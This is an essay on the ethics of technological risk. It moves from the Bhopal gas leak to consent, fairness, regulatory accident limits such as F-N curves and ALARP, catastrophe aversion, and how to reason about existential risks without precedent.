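Union Carbide, an American chemical company, owned just over half of the Indian subsidiary that ran the plant. The Indian government and other local investors held the rest. The plant made a pesticide called Sevin, and from 1980 it also made methyl isocyanate (MIC), a poisonous ingredient it had previously imported. The state government had chosen a zone outside the city for dangerous industries, taking the prevailing winds into account. According to Eckerman and Børsen, in *Corporate and Governmental Responsibilities for Preventing Chemical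 Disasters*, the government made an exception for Union Carbide and let it build the MIC unit at its existing site near the railway station.

By 1984 demand for the pesticide had fallen and the company was trying to sell the plant. Broughton (2005), in *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, reports that three safety systems were out of use. Staff had drained the coolant from the MIC tank's refrigeration unit. They had turned off the scrubber, which neutralised escaping gas, three weeks before the leak, and the flare had not worked for three months. When water entered the tank, nothing stopped the reaction. The gas escaped at about 1 a.m., and the main public alarm sounded roughly an hour later.

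Most of those who died immediately lived in a poor settlement next to the plant. Many residents fled downwind because nobody had told them what to do in a leak. People who spent the night on an upper floor recovered better, which suggests that simple advice would have reduced the harm.

The company knew much more than the residents. Its 1982 safety audit listed 61 hazards, 30 of them major. The workers' union distributed 6,000 posters about the danger, and a local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, published warnings from 1982 onwards, according to Moneycontrol's *Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (2021). The danger was therefore not a complete secret, but a journalist's warnings could not replace an emergency plan. Union Carbide's manual described MIC as similar to tear gas but many times more lethal, yet after the leak company doctors claimed it was just like tear gas.

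Nobody knows how many people died at Bhopal. The state government told a court in 2006 that the toll was 3,787, while survivors' organisations put it at 25,000 or more, according to Hindustan Times' *36th Bhopal gas tragedy anniversary* (2020). Part of the difference is the period covered. Amnesty International's *Dodging Responsibility* (2021) gives 7,000 to 10,000 deaths in the immediate aftermath and another 15,000 over the next 20 years. But the early count is also uncertain, because police dumped some bodies in a river without registering them. Eckerman and Børsen think that at least 8,000 people died within days. By October 2003 officials had compensated 15,310 surviving relatives of people killed. That number is consistent with a toll of 3,787 only if each death led to about four awards on average.

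An Indian law of March 1985 gave the government the sole right to represent the victims of the Bhopal gas leak. The government was then acting as lawyer for people harmed by a plant it had approved and partly owned. It refused Union Carbide's offer of $350 million and demanded $3.3 billion, then settled in February 1989 for $470 million. Union Carbide's shares rose 7 per cent when the company announced the deal. The settlement was based on about 3,000 deaths and 102,000 permanent disabilities, or roughly $4,500 per victim. The number of recognised victims later rose to about 573,000, which reduced the average to $820 before interest.

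### Complaints that a total leaves out

The Bhopal plant was also unacceptable by an expected-harm calculation, because keeping the refrigeration running would have cost very little compared with the lives at risk. Counting deaths therefore gives the right answer in this case. But even if every safety device had worked, and the pesticide had prevented enough hunger to outweigh the remaining danger, residents could still have complained that nobody had asked for their consent and that most of the benefit went to people who lived somewhere safer.

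*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) gives an example in which minimising expected deaths conflicts with fairness. Gas is leaking inside a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who has a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas outside, where 10,000 people would each have a one in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman results in 0.9 expected deaths, compared with 10 from releasing the gas. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to the repairman and infringe his rights.

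That is hard to accept when about ten neighbours would die instead, since they have rights too. But the example shows that something besides the number of deaths matters, because most people would judge it very differently if the repairman volunteered. Starr's work on voluntary risk suggested the same thing.

Shrader-Frechette distinguishes imposed societal risks from chosen individual ones, and thinks that anyone who exposes one group to more danger than another must justify the difference. She also doubts much of the consent that companies obtain. People with savings and other job offers can usually refuse to live or work near a dangerous plant, so those who agree are often those least able to refuse. She calls this the consent dilemma. The fact that families stayed beside the Bhopal plant is weak evidence that they accepted the risk, even though they could in theory have moved.

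The economist John Harsanyi thought it irrational to give up large benefits to avoid an unlikely disaster. He imagined someone in New York who is offered a better job in Chicago but would have to fly there. A person who looked only at the worst outcome would refuse because the plane might crash, and by the same reasoning could never cross a street. Vanderheiden (2011), in *Confronting risks*, replies that the traveller is choosing for herself. He compares an imposed risk to a bet that pays two people $1,000 each if it succeeds but kills only one of them if it fails. The person who is not at risk has no right to place that bet without asking the one who is, however good the odds.

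A better defence of judging risks by total deaths is that gains and losses even out over many decisions. Someone who lives near a reactor may get power from a dam that endangers people in another valley. If governments always minimise expected deaths, most people should end up safer. This argument is convincing when the dangers fall on different people each time, but they often fall on the same people. Those worst affected at Bhopal were among the poorest in a city that already lacked working sewers and had running water for only a few hours a day.

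Refusing a technology can also impose risks without consent. Germans who breathed more coal smoke after their reactors closed had not all agreed to it, and climate change will mostly hurt people in poorer countries and later generations. Vanderheiden concludes that no electorate could fairly choose between nuclear power and fossil fuels, because each endangers a different group. Lack of consent is therefore a reason to object to a reactor, but it does not show that closing it is better.

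### A right that a fair system can override

*Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (Hansson, 2003) starts from the claim that everyone has a prima facie moral right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless there is a good enough reason to override it. Without that qualification, the right would forbid driving, since every driver slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian will die. Requiring everyone's actual consent would have much the same result, because any one person could veto an activity, creating what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates".

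One could say that the right not to be put at risk applies only above some probability of harm, such as one in a million. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out in 1974 that people who believe in strict rights think stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. They recognise no minimum harm, so they have no obvious basis for a minimum probability. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, adds that a fixed limit would ignore benefits. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of death may be acceptable for a vaccine but not for a practical joke.

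Hansson answers that people can exchange risks. I accept the danger from your driving, and in return you accept the danger from mine. The exchange can include different activities, so someone who never drives may still gain from ambulances and deliveries. On this view, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Each exposed person has to gain, so a benefit to the rest of the country cannot make up for a loss to people living near the hazard. The system must also be equitable, because a company could otherwise expose a village to serious danger in return for a tiny benefit.

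Vanderheiden derives a similar test by comparing a government to the manager of a pension fund. The manager may buy a volatile share without asking every member, because all members gain or lose in proportion to their holdings. But she may not risk everyone's savings for the benefit of a few.

The requirement that each person gains can be expressed in dollars. The NRC's guidance implies that preventing one death is worth about $10 million. If a reactor's neighbour has a one in a million chance each year of dying in an accident, that risk is valued at $10 a year, and a $100 saving on electricity outweighs it. If the chance is one in 10,000, the risk is valued at $1,000 a year, and the saving is far too small to offset it.

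One objection to Hansson is that deciding what counts as "equitable" is as hard as the original problem. Another is that a social system is too large to check. India's income per head almost tripled in the 20 years after Bhopal, but that growth did not depend on draining the plant's refrigeration unit, so it cannot be used to defend the plant as part of a system that benefited its neighbours. Whether a well-run plant belongs to such a system is harder to decide, and Hansson has no formula for deciding it. But his view does require a company to show its neighbours that they gain, whereas the usual approach requires the neighbours to show that the country loses.

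### Nuclear power as a social experiment

People can give informed consent to a risk only if someone knows what the risk is, and with a new technology nobody does. Engineers can test a pump in a laboratory, but they learn how often reactors melt down only by running them near the public. *The Ethics of Nuclear Power* (2012), by the philosophers Behnam Taebi, Sabine Roeser and Ibo van de Poel, proposes dealing with this by treating nuclear power as an ongoing social experiment and continuing to ask whether it is still acceptable.

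Van de Poel had also contributed to a collection of essays prompted by Fukushima. In its introduction, *Fukushima Daiichi, Normal Accidents, and Moral Responsibility*, Hale (2011) asks, among other questions, which communities must bear risks for the benefit of many. Van de Poel assesses a technology the way an ethics committee assesses a drug trial. The committee needs to know that the researchers will watch for harm and stop if they find it, but not how dangerous the drug is in advance.

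Van de Poel's *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) lists 16 conditions. To limit harm, there must be no other reasonable way to get the knowledge, and those in charge must expand the experiment gradually, monitor the results and be able to stop. The people exposed must know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw. A democratically legitimate body must approve it, and its hazards and benefits must be fairly distributed. Vulnerable people should be left out, get extra protection or particularly benefit from the technology. Any harm should be reversible or, if that is impossible, compensated.

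The Bhopal plant would have failed most of these conditions. Nuclear power meets some of them, but the withdrawal condition is a serious problem. Unlike a patient in a drug trial, who can simply leave, a family living near a reactor can withdraw only by giving up its home. Approval by an elected body does not solve this, since a majority can vote to expose a minority. The conditions also have no fixed weights, so two people could accept all 16 and still disagree about whether to build a plant.

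Running reactors is also a slow way to learn about rare disasters, and the clearest evidence would come from the accident everyone wanted to avoid. Near misses provide evidence earlier, but only if someone passes it on, which did not happen after the one at Davis-Besse.

### What emotions can reveal

Roeser argues, most fully in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018), that emotions can reveal moral facts about risk. One such fact would be that it is unfair to store poison beside people who cannot afford to move. In her view, emotions such as indignation and sympathy contain judgements, so someone who feels nothing on reading about Bhopal may have missed something important. She rejects the idea that experts have the facts and the public has only feelings that distort them.

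One objection is that emotions also respond to vividness, as when the students who imagined an electric shock largely ignored its probability. Emotions also reflect prejudice. Many of the people affected at Bhopal were poor and Muslim, and Eckerman and Børsen suggest that attitudes to caste and religion may have contributed to the authorities' neglect of them. Officials who felt no sympathy for these families had no emotional signal that something was wrong.

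Roeser replies that people can use one emotion to correct another. Sympathy for coal miners, for example, can moderate fear of reactors. *The ethics of nuclear energy* (2019) likewise rejects both ignoring the public's emotions and treating them as sufficient reason to restrict a technology. It calls these mistakes the technocratic and populist pitfalls.

But people need facts and arguments to decide which emotion should give way. Indignation about Bhopal is still justified after one checks what the company knew and which safety devices were off. The fear that led Greek women to end wanted pregnancies after Chernobyl was not justified once one knew how low the doses were. Emotions therefore seem a better guide to unfairness than to probability. This claim is narrower than Roeser's, but it still gives officials a reason to find out why residents are angry before sending them more statistics.

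### People who are not yet born

The Bhopal settlement also affected people who were born after it. ETV Bharat's *Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (2025) reports that the government has disposed of 337 tonnes of waste from the factory, but that 8,000 to 10,000 tonnes remain buried there and are polluting the groundwater. The campaigner Rachna Dhingra estimates that the polluted area covers about 40 square kilometres, but says nobody has tested it adequately since 2018 (Chaturvedi, *National Pollution Control Day*, 2026). Survivors' organisations want the government to return to the Supreme Court and seek compensation for later generations (Hindustan Times, *42 years after Bhopal gas tragedy, survivors renew calls for cleanup*, 2026). The extent of the harm is uncertain, but a child who drinks polluted water today did not consent to the plant or the settlement.

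In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that traditional ethics was badly equipped for such cases. It dealt mainly with people living at the same time, because human actions had rarely reached much further. Modern technology can harm people thousands of years from now. Jonas proposed a duty to act only in ways compatible with the lasting survival of genuine human life. His model was a parent's responsibility for a newborn, which does not depend on the child's consent or on getting anything in return. Jonas's duty fills a gap in Hansson's account, because we can endanger people in the distant future but they cannot exchange risks with us.

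Jonas also wanted people to give more weight to bad forecasts than to good ones. That is little help when every option has a bad forecast, as when a country must choose between leaving nuclear waste and adding to climate change.

In *The Morally Desirable Option for Nuclear Power Production*, Taebi applies a similar duty to reactors, arguing that people alive today must not harm or endanger later generations. Spent fuel remains dangerous for about 200,000 years. Reprocessing it and reusing the plutonium can reduce that to roughly 10,000 years, which helps protect later generations but creates extra risks for people today, including the risk that someone will use the plutonium for weapons.

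Nobody can ask the unborn for consent, so someone has to decide for them. Vanderheiden describes governments as trustees, who may impose a risk only if the people affected could reasonably agree to it. Hansson doubts that imagined consent can settle much, because real people follow different rules when they face risks and there is no reason to assume that imaginary people would agree. The idea can still rule out some policies. For the proposed waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the US Environmental Protection Agency limited a neighbour's dose to 0.15 millisieverts a year for the first 10,000 years but allowed 1 millisievert a year after that. The higher dose is only about a sixth of what the average American already receives, but someone born in 12,000 years would have no reason to accept weaker protection because of their date of birth.

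Engineers can also leave later generations a choice by designing a repository that lets people remove the waste if they find a better way to treat it. But a repository that is easy to open needs guarding, and future people have not agreed to guard it. Sealing it permanently spares them that work but makes it much harder for them to change the decision.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a major energy policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries it will have changed who exists. A person harmed by the policy's waste might never have been born under a different one, so she cannot say that the policy made her worse off. Parfit still objected to the harm, but he thought the objection could not depend on a particular person being worse off.

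Jonas's duty avoids the problem because it concerns humanity as a whole, and an expected-harm total avoids it because it counts each death equally, whoever dies. Consent and individual rights are much harder to apply to distant generations, so counting deaths is more useful in their case than it was for the neighbours at Bhopal. But analysts must not discount future deaths as if they were future costs. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, one death today counts as much as about 17,000 deaths in 200 years.

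## Whether one large accident is worse than many small ones

If every death counts equally, 100 deaths in one explosion are as bad as 100 deaths in 100 separate falls. Many regulators have thought the explosion is worse. Their view, called catastrophe aversion, is a preference for many small accidents over one large accident with the same expected deaths.

Suppose a country must choose between two technologies. The familiar one causes 1,000 accidents a year that each kill one person. The new one causes no small accidents but has a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people. Both have 1,000 expected deaths a year, but the new technology has about a 90 per cent chance of running for a century without killing anyone.

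Analysts who want large accidents to count for more often raise the number of deaths in each accident to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.2, the yearly totals are:

familiar technology: 1,000 × 1^1.2 = 1,000

new technology: 0.001 × 1,000,000^1.2 ≈ 15,800

The new technology now looks about 16 times as bad as the familiar one. With a power of 1.2, an accident with ten times as many deaths counts as about 16 times as bad, so each death counts about 1.6 times as much. Going from one death to a million takes six tenfold steps, so each death in a million-death accident counts about 16 times as much as a death in a one-death accident. With a power of 2, the new technology would look a million times as bad as the familiar one, and with a power below 1, the new technology would look better. Accident records cannot show which power is right, because choosing one is a judgement about how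 bad large accidents are.

The weighting also makes the total depend on what counts as one accident, a problem that already arose with the three meltdowns at Fukushima. If linked explosions at three plants kill 100 people each, the weighted harm is 25 per cent greater when the analyst counts them as one accident rather than three.

### Drawing a limit on a graph

Regulators have usually used an F-N curve to express their attitude to large accidents. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, how often accidents kill N or more people. The curve never rises, because accidents that kill at least 100 people cannot be more frequent than accidents that kill at least 10. Each step along either axis normally represents a tenfold change. A regulator can draw a straight line across the graph and object to any plant whose curve goes above it.

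The idea goes back to F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority. In 1967 he criticised the practice of dividing reactor accidents into credible and incredible ones, and proposed considering the whole range. His graph related the size of a release of radioactive iodine, rather than the number of deaths, to its frequency. He drew a limit on the graph that required a release ten times as large to be about 30 times as rare.

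The slope of the line expresses catastrophe aversion. If accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare, the slope is −1, and accidents that kill 10 to 100 people are allowed to cause as many expected deaths as accidents that kill 100 to 1,000. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) treats any steeper line as catastrophe averse.

The Netherlands adopted a risk criterion with a slope of −2 for hazardous industrial sites, so accidents with ten times as many deaths had to be 100 times as rare. Local authorities could exceed this "orientation value" if they gave reasons. Since January 2024, a new planning law has put more emphasis on zones around hazardous sites where authorities must consider fires, explosions and toxic clouds.

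Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety, set a single point instead of a line. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. In later advice to inspectors, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, it extended this point into a line with a slope of −1. (COMAH stands for the Control of Major Accident Hazards regulations.)

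| Deaths in one accident | British limit, extended with a slope of −1 | Dutch orientation value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1 billion a year |

The Dutch figures are stricter partly because they describe a target, while the British limit is the highest risk HSE would tolerate. But the gap widens from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10,000 as accidents get larger, because the Dutch line is steeper. Nobody can verify a frequency of one in a billion a year, so the Dutch figure at the bottom of the table depends entirely on the kind of calculation that missed common-cause failures.

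HSE based Britain's general limit on a political judgement about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames, where a cluster of dangerous installations stood close to housing. Ministers judged the risk there just tolerable after Parliament had discussed it and the operators had made improvements. HSE warned that the limit might not suit other dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

HSE later estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the limit. It did not close them. It advised inspectors not to enforce improvements where the only problem was the number of people who might die in a single accident, though it encouraged companies to make cheap improvements voluntarily. HSE has since withdrawn that advice.

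F-N lines also have a logical flaw. Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander showed in 1997 that a regulator who applies one judges each plant only by the worst point on its curve. Suppose a plant's only possible major accident would kill 50 people and has a one in 4,000 chance of happening each year. The plant has 0.0125 expected deaths a year and fails the British test. Another plant could have accidents that kill 5, 50 or 500 people, with yearly chances of one in 700, one in 7,000 and one in 70,000. It passes at every point. But it has more expected deaths, 0.021 a year, and could kill 500 people at once, so even someone who strongly dislikes large accidents should prefer the first plant.

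### As low as reasonably practicable

A British plant that stays within the limits must still reduce its risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). ALARP resembles the American ALARA rule for radiation doses but covers industrial dangers in general. It comes from a 1949 court case, Edwards v National Coal Board, about how much a mine owner had to spend to prevent a roof fall.

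Britain's Health and Safety Executive sorts risks to individuals into three bands. It normally treats a risk as unacceptable, whatever the benefits, if the yearly chance of death is above one in 1,000 for workers or one in 10,000 for members of the public. Below one in a million, it rarely asks for more than good practice. In between, a risk is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means the operator has to look for further safety measures and adopt each one unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

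Suppose a blast wall would prevent 0.2 expected deaths over a plant's lifetime. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so the wall is worth £330,000. If it costs £1 million, the ratio of cost to benefit is about three. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the wall, but an inspector might still require it if the plant's risk were close to the unacceptable level. HSE expected the acceptable ratio to rise with the risk. It mentioned ten as a possible maximum but had no agreed formula for the values in between.

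The ALARP rule gives regulators another way to put extra weight on large accidents. In *COMAH Safety Reports*, HSE cites its legal guidance that a judgement about gross disproportion should reflect the possibility of many people dying at once. But HSE told inspectors to rely on expected deaths in their calculations, because recent research had questioned giving larger accidents extra mathematical weight. British policy has therefore been less averse to catastrophe than its F-N limit might suggest.

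### The American reactor goals

The NRC took a different approach in the safety goals it adopted in 1986. For an average person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of being killed quickly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. The NRC set the same percentage for cancer deaths, relative to the risk of dying of cancer from all other causes. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) points out that readers could mistake the 0.1 per cent, which is a share of other risks, for the chance of a fatal accident. If other accidents kill about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, the goal for quick deaths is at most 5 in 10 million a year.

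These numerical goals give no extra weight to large accidents and do not limit the total number of deaths. If 1,000 people near a reactor each face a risk of death of 5 in 10 million a year, there are 0.0005 expected deaths a year. If 100,000 people near another reactor face the same risk, there are 0.05, but both reactors meet the goal. The NRC also said that the total risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other ways of generating electricity, but it gave no number.

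### Why many deaths at once might be worse

Some kinds of harm grow faster than the number of deaths. A hospital that can treat 50 people with severe burns cannot treat 5,000, so some victims of a large accident die from injuries they would have survived in a smaller one. A village can bring up the children of one couple who die, but it may not survive as a community if it loses most of its adults. A large accident can also lead a government to abandon an industry, as Germany did with nuclear power after Fukushima.

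In 2007, Sunstein compared the certain loss of 200 lives with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million, about two-thirds of the American population. The expected deaths are equal, but he thought the government should remove the danger to the 200 million first, because their deaths would be much more than a million times as bad as the deaths of 200 people. This is persuasive because the survivors would also lose most of the institutions and services they depend on.

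Extra weight is harder to defend for the accidents that regulators usually deal with, because an analyst can count most of the additional harm directly. People who die because a hospital is full already belong in the death toll, and the destruction of a village can be counted separately, as displacement was at Fukushima. Raising the number of deaths to a power as well would count the same harm twice.

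The number of deaths is also a poor guide to that additional harm. A plane crash may kill 300 people from 300 different towns without destroying any community. The formula, which raises the number of deaths to a power, gives Three Mile Island no weight because nobody died, despite the accident's influence on the industry. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1984) concluded that no formula based only on the number of deaths can represent an accident's effect on society, partly because such a formula leaves out the accident's signal value.

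Sometimes it is better for deaths to happen together. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which has a fatal defect, though nobody knows which. If they fly separately, one of them will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, they have a one in four chance of all dying, but otherwise they all survive. Each person's risk is the same either way, and Schelling thought they should fly together. But the US president and vice-president travel separately, because the country needs at least one of them to survive.

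The main argument against giving extra weight to large accidents is that each victim loses just as much whether she dies alone or with thousands of others. If the number of deaths is raised to the power of 1.2, reducing the deaths in an accident from 1,000 to 999 counts for about 4.8 times as much as saving the only victim of another accident. A rescue service that followed this rule would save one person from the large accident rather than four people from four single-victim accidents. Very few people would accept that, and it would be just as strange for a regulator to spend its safety budget the same way.

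### The conflict with fairness

Catastrophe aversion can also conflict with the wish to share risks fairly. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney considered people who judge outcomes only by the number of deaths. He proved that if they prefer to spread a given risk more evenly, they must be willing to accept a greater chance of many deaths.

Suppose Ann and Ben live near a hazard. Either Ann bears all the risk, or they share it so that each has an independent 10 per cent chance of dying.

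| | Ann bears all the risk | Ann and Ben share it |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's chance of dying | 20% | 10% |
| Ben's chance of dying | 0% | 10% |
| Nobody dies | 80% | 81% |
| Exactly one dies | 20% | 18% |
| Both die | 0% | 1% |

The expected number of deaths is 0.2 whether or not the risk is shared. Sharing it makes it slightly more likely that both people will die, and slightly more likely that neither will. Someone who judges only by the number of deaths will therefore prefer sharing only if they consider two deaths less than twice as bad as one. Raising the number of deaths to the power of 1.2 makes two deaths about 2.3 times as bad as one, which favours leaving all the risk with Ann.

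Keeney assumed that the individual risks are independent, which is often false for major accidents. If Ann and Ben take turns at a dangerous job that stops after the first fatal accident, each could have a 10 per cent chance of dying, but they could never both die. Sharing the risk this way would be fairer without making a catastrophe more likely. Rheinberger and Treich note that fairness and avoiding catastrophe still conflict if moving risk from the more exposed person to the less exposed one does not make their deaths less correlated.

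A person who cares about who bears a risk, as well as how many people die, can consistently value both fairness and avoiding catastrophes, but must still decide how much of one to give up for the other. Building a chemical plant beside a village instead of a city reduces the number of people it could kill at once but concentrates the danger on the villagers. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has limits for both individual risk and large accidents, but these do not determine which of two sites to choose when both sites meet the limits.

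### What people prefer

Regulators have sometimes defended giving large accidents extra weight by appealing to public opinion. In 1975 the NRC wrote that the public seemed to accept much more total harm from many small accidents than from rare, severe ones, but surveys have mostly found the opposite.

Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70 per cent chose to reduce the small accidents, even though reducing the large ones would have lowered expected deaths by 10 per cent. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies published between 1981 and 2012. In 13, people accepted a greater risk of many deaths at once; in three, they were catastrophe averse; and in three, the results were mixed.

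One of the exceptions, *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, was a direct response to Keeney. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) asked 118 people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and an independent one in 100 chance of death for each member. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but the independent risks carry a 26 per cent chance that two or more people die. One hundred people preferred the certain death. When Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin repeated the question in 1988, 42 of 53 people chose the independent risks.

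Keller and Sarin also asked how to divide a scarce medicine among 100 islanders. Giving everyone the same dose would leave each with a 10 per cent chance of dying. Giving it all to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5 per cent chance and the 50 southerners with a 15 per cent chance. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses. This is weak evidence that people accept catastrophe, though Rheinberger and Treich count it as such. The expected number of deaths is ten either way, and the standard deviation, which measures how much the toll is likely to vary, is 3.0 with equal doses and 2.96 if the northerners get all the medicine. Participants were almost certainly responding to fairness, and their answers about which option was fairer closely matched their choices.

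A survey about the London Underground is better evidence because it included direct questions about accidents. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes reported in 1995 that only 20 per cent of 222 respondents thought 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. About two-thirds thought the separate accidents were worse.

How people judge large accidents depends on the type of accident. In a 2006 study of electricity generation, Kenshi Itaoka and colleagues found that people focused on how many deaths a nuclear accident could cause and paid little attention to its probability. But in Rheinberger's 2010 study of road accidents, people's choices fitted a model in which the badness of an accident is the number of deaths raised to the power of 0.84. Applied to the choice at the start of this section, that model would make the new technology only about a ninth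 as bad as the familiar one. Dread of radiation may explain the difference between the two studies better than any general attitude to the number of deaths.

Officials may also differ from the public they represent. In a 1991 study, 22 senior French administrators were strongly catastrophe averse, perhaps because they were responsible for local safety. Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues found in 2012 that the Swedish public preferred to prevent frequent accidents that each killed one person. About 40 per cent of public administrators preferred to prevent small accidents, another 40 per cent to prevent large ones, and the rest had no preference.

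All these choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they reveal little about what people would want if a whole city were at risk. The wording can also reverse the answers. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described the options by how many people would die, 78 per cent of participants preferred to gamble on saving everyone, but when they described the same options by how many would be saved, 72 per cent preferred to save 200 people for certain.

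Some of the apparent acceptance of catastrophe may also come from a failure to imagine its scale. In 1997, David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues described this as "psychophysical numbing", in which people become less sensitive to each additional death as the death toll rises. If numbing explains the survey results, they are a poor reason to give large accidents less weight, but they still undermine the claim that the public wants large accidents to count for more. Regulators who give them extra weight should be able to name the additional harm they want to prevent.

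## Catastrophes with no precedent and no upper limit

The gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people, but most of the city survived, and investigators could work out what had gone wrong. Every technological disaster so far has been limited in this way. Accident records can therefore help an engineer estimate how often a chemical plant will poison people nearby, but they contain no case of a technology ending civilisation.

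Philosophers use the term existential risk for the possibility of an event that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, such as a global nuclear war or a very large asteroid impact. When the danger is new, the fact that it has not yet happened is only weak evidence that it is unlikely. There has been no nuclear war since 1945, but even if the chance of one had been 1 per cent each year, the world would still have had about a 44 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one.

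### The anthropic shadow

The record of natural dangers is much longer, since geologists can find craters and volcanic ash that are millions of years old. But Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this record is biased, because nobody can find evidence of a disaster that would have prevented them from existing. They call the part of history hidden by this bias the anthropic shadow.

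The paper's simplest example is a volcanic eruption so large that humanity has only a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Suppose that the chance of such an eruption in any million years is 50 per cent, and imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. About 500 have no eruption, and people survive on 50 of the 500 that do. That leaves 550 planets with people to study the rocks, and only 50 of these, or one in 11, show signs of an eruption. The true chance is 5.5 times the rate that survivors see. If such eruptions always killed everyone, nobody would ever find one in their planet's past, however common they were.

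Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this leaves out an important piece of evidence, our own survival. Long survival is unlikely if deadly eruptions are common. Suppose people have survived 11 periods of a million years each and find traces of exactly one eruption. The table shows how likely this is at two eruption rates.

| | If the chance per period is 1 in 2 | If it is 1 in 11 |
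|---|---|---|
| Surviving all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Finding exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% |
| Both | 0.05% | 3.9% |

Survivors are about four times as likely to find one eruption if the higher rate is correct, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. But people are about 280 times as likely to survive if the lower rate is correct. Together, these favour the lower rate by a factor of about 72, so the survivors are right to trust the frequency they see.

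Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's rocks. Her existence does not depend on Earth's history, so she can treat our long survival as ordinary evidence that the danger is low. Thomas acknowledges that his argument relies on a disputed view about how to reason from one's own existence. But it is hard to see why the Martian should learn more from the same rocks than we can.

Our history may be reassuring about natural extinction. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction had been one in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million. We can infer very little from this about nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, because our ancestors did not have them.

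### When the safety argument may be wrong

When a type of catastrophe has never happened, people have to rely on theory to assess its risk. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) began operating near New York in 2000, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions across the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One team calculated that the risk was below one in 500 million per year of operation.

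Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a figure like this is the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the total probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, she thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance of disaster. Then:

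10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's estimate. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths rises from eight to about 8,000. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so rechecking it may be more useful than refining the estimate.

The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than one in 1,000. A study cited by Ord and colleagues estimated that journals would retract 0.1 to 1 per cent of biomedical papers if every journal faced the same scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists make mistakes even when the stakes are high. In 1954 American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

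The result depends just as much on the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, for which there is hardly any evidence. If we assume that chance is one in a million, the total chance of disaster is still only one in 500 million, twice the report's estimate. A bad argument for safety does not show that a machine is dangerous, because people often give bad arguments for things that are true.

In 2005, five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued that its safety report had ignored the anthropic shadow, which arises because people would observe a surviving Earth however dangerous such collisions were. But their corrected argument put the risk below one in a trillion a year, which was lower than the report's original limit. Ord and colleagues treat the omission as a demonstrated flaw, but if Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow, it was not a flaw.

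When people feared that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would create a black hole, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Nobody can be that sure their calculation is free of mistakes, and the same applies to the estimate of one in 10 quadrillion that the Atomic Energy Commission's contractor produced for reactors in the 1960s.

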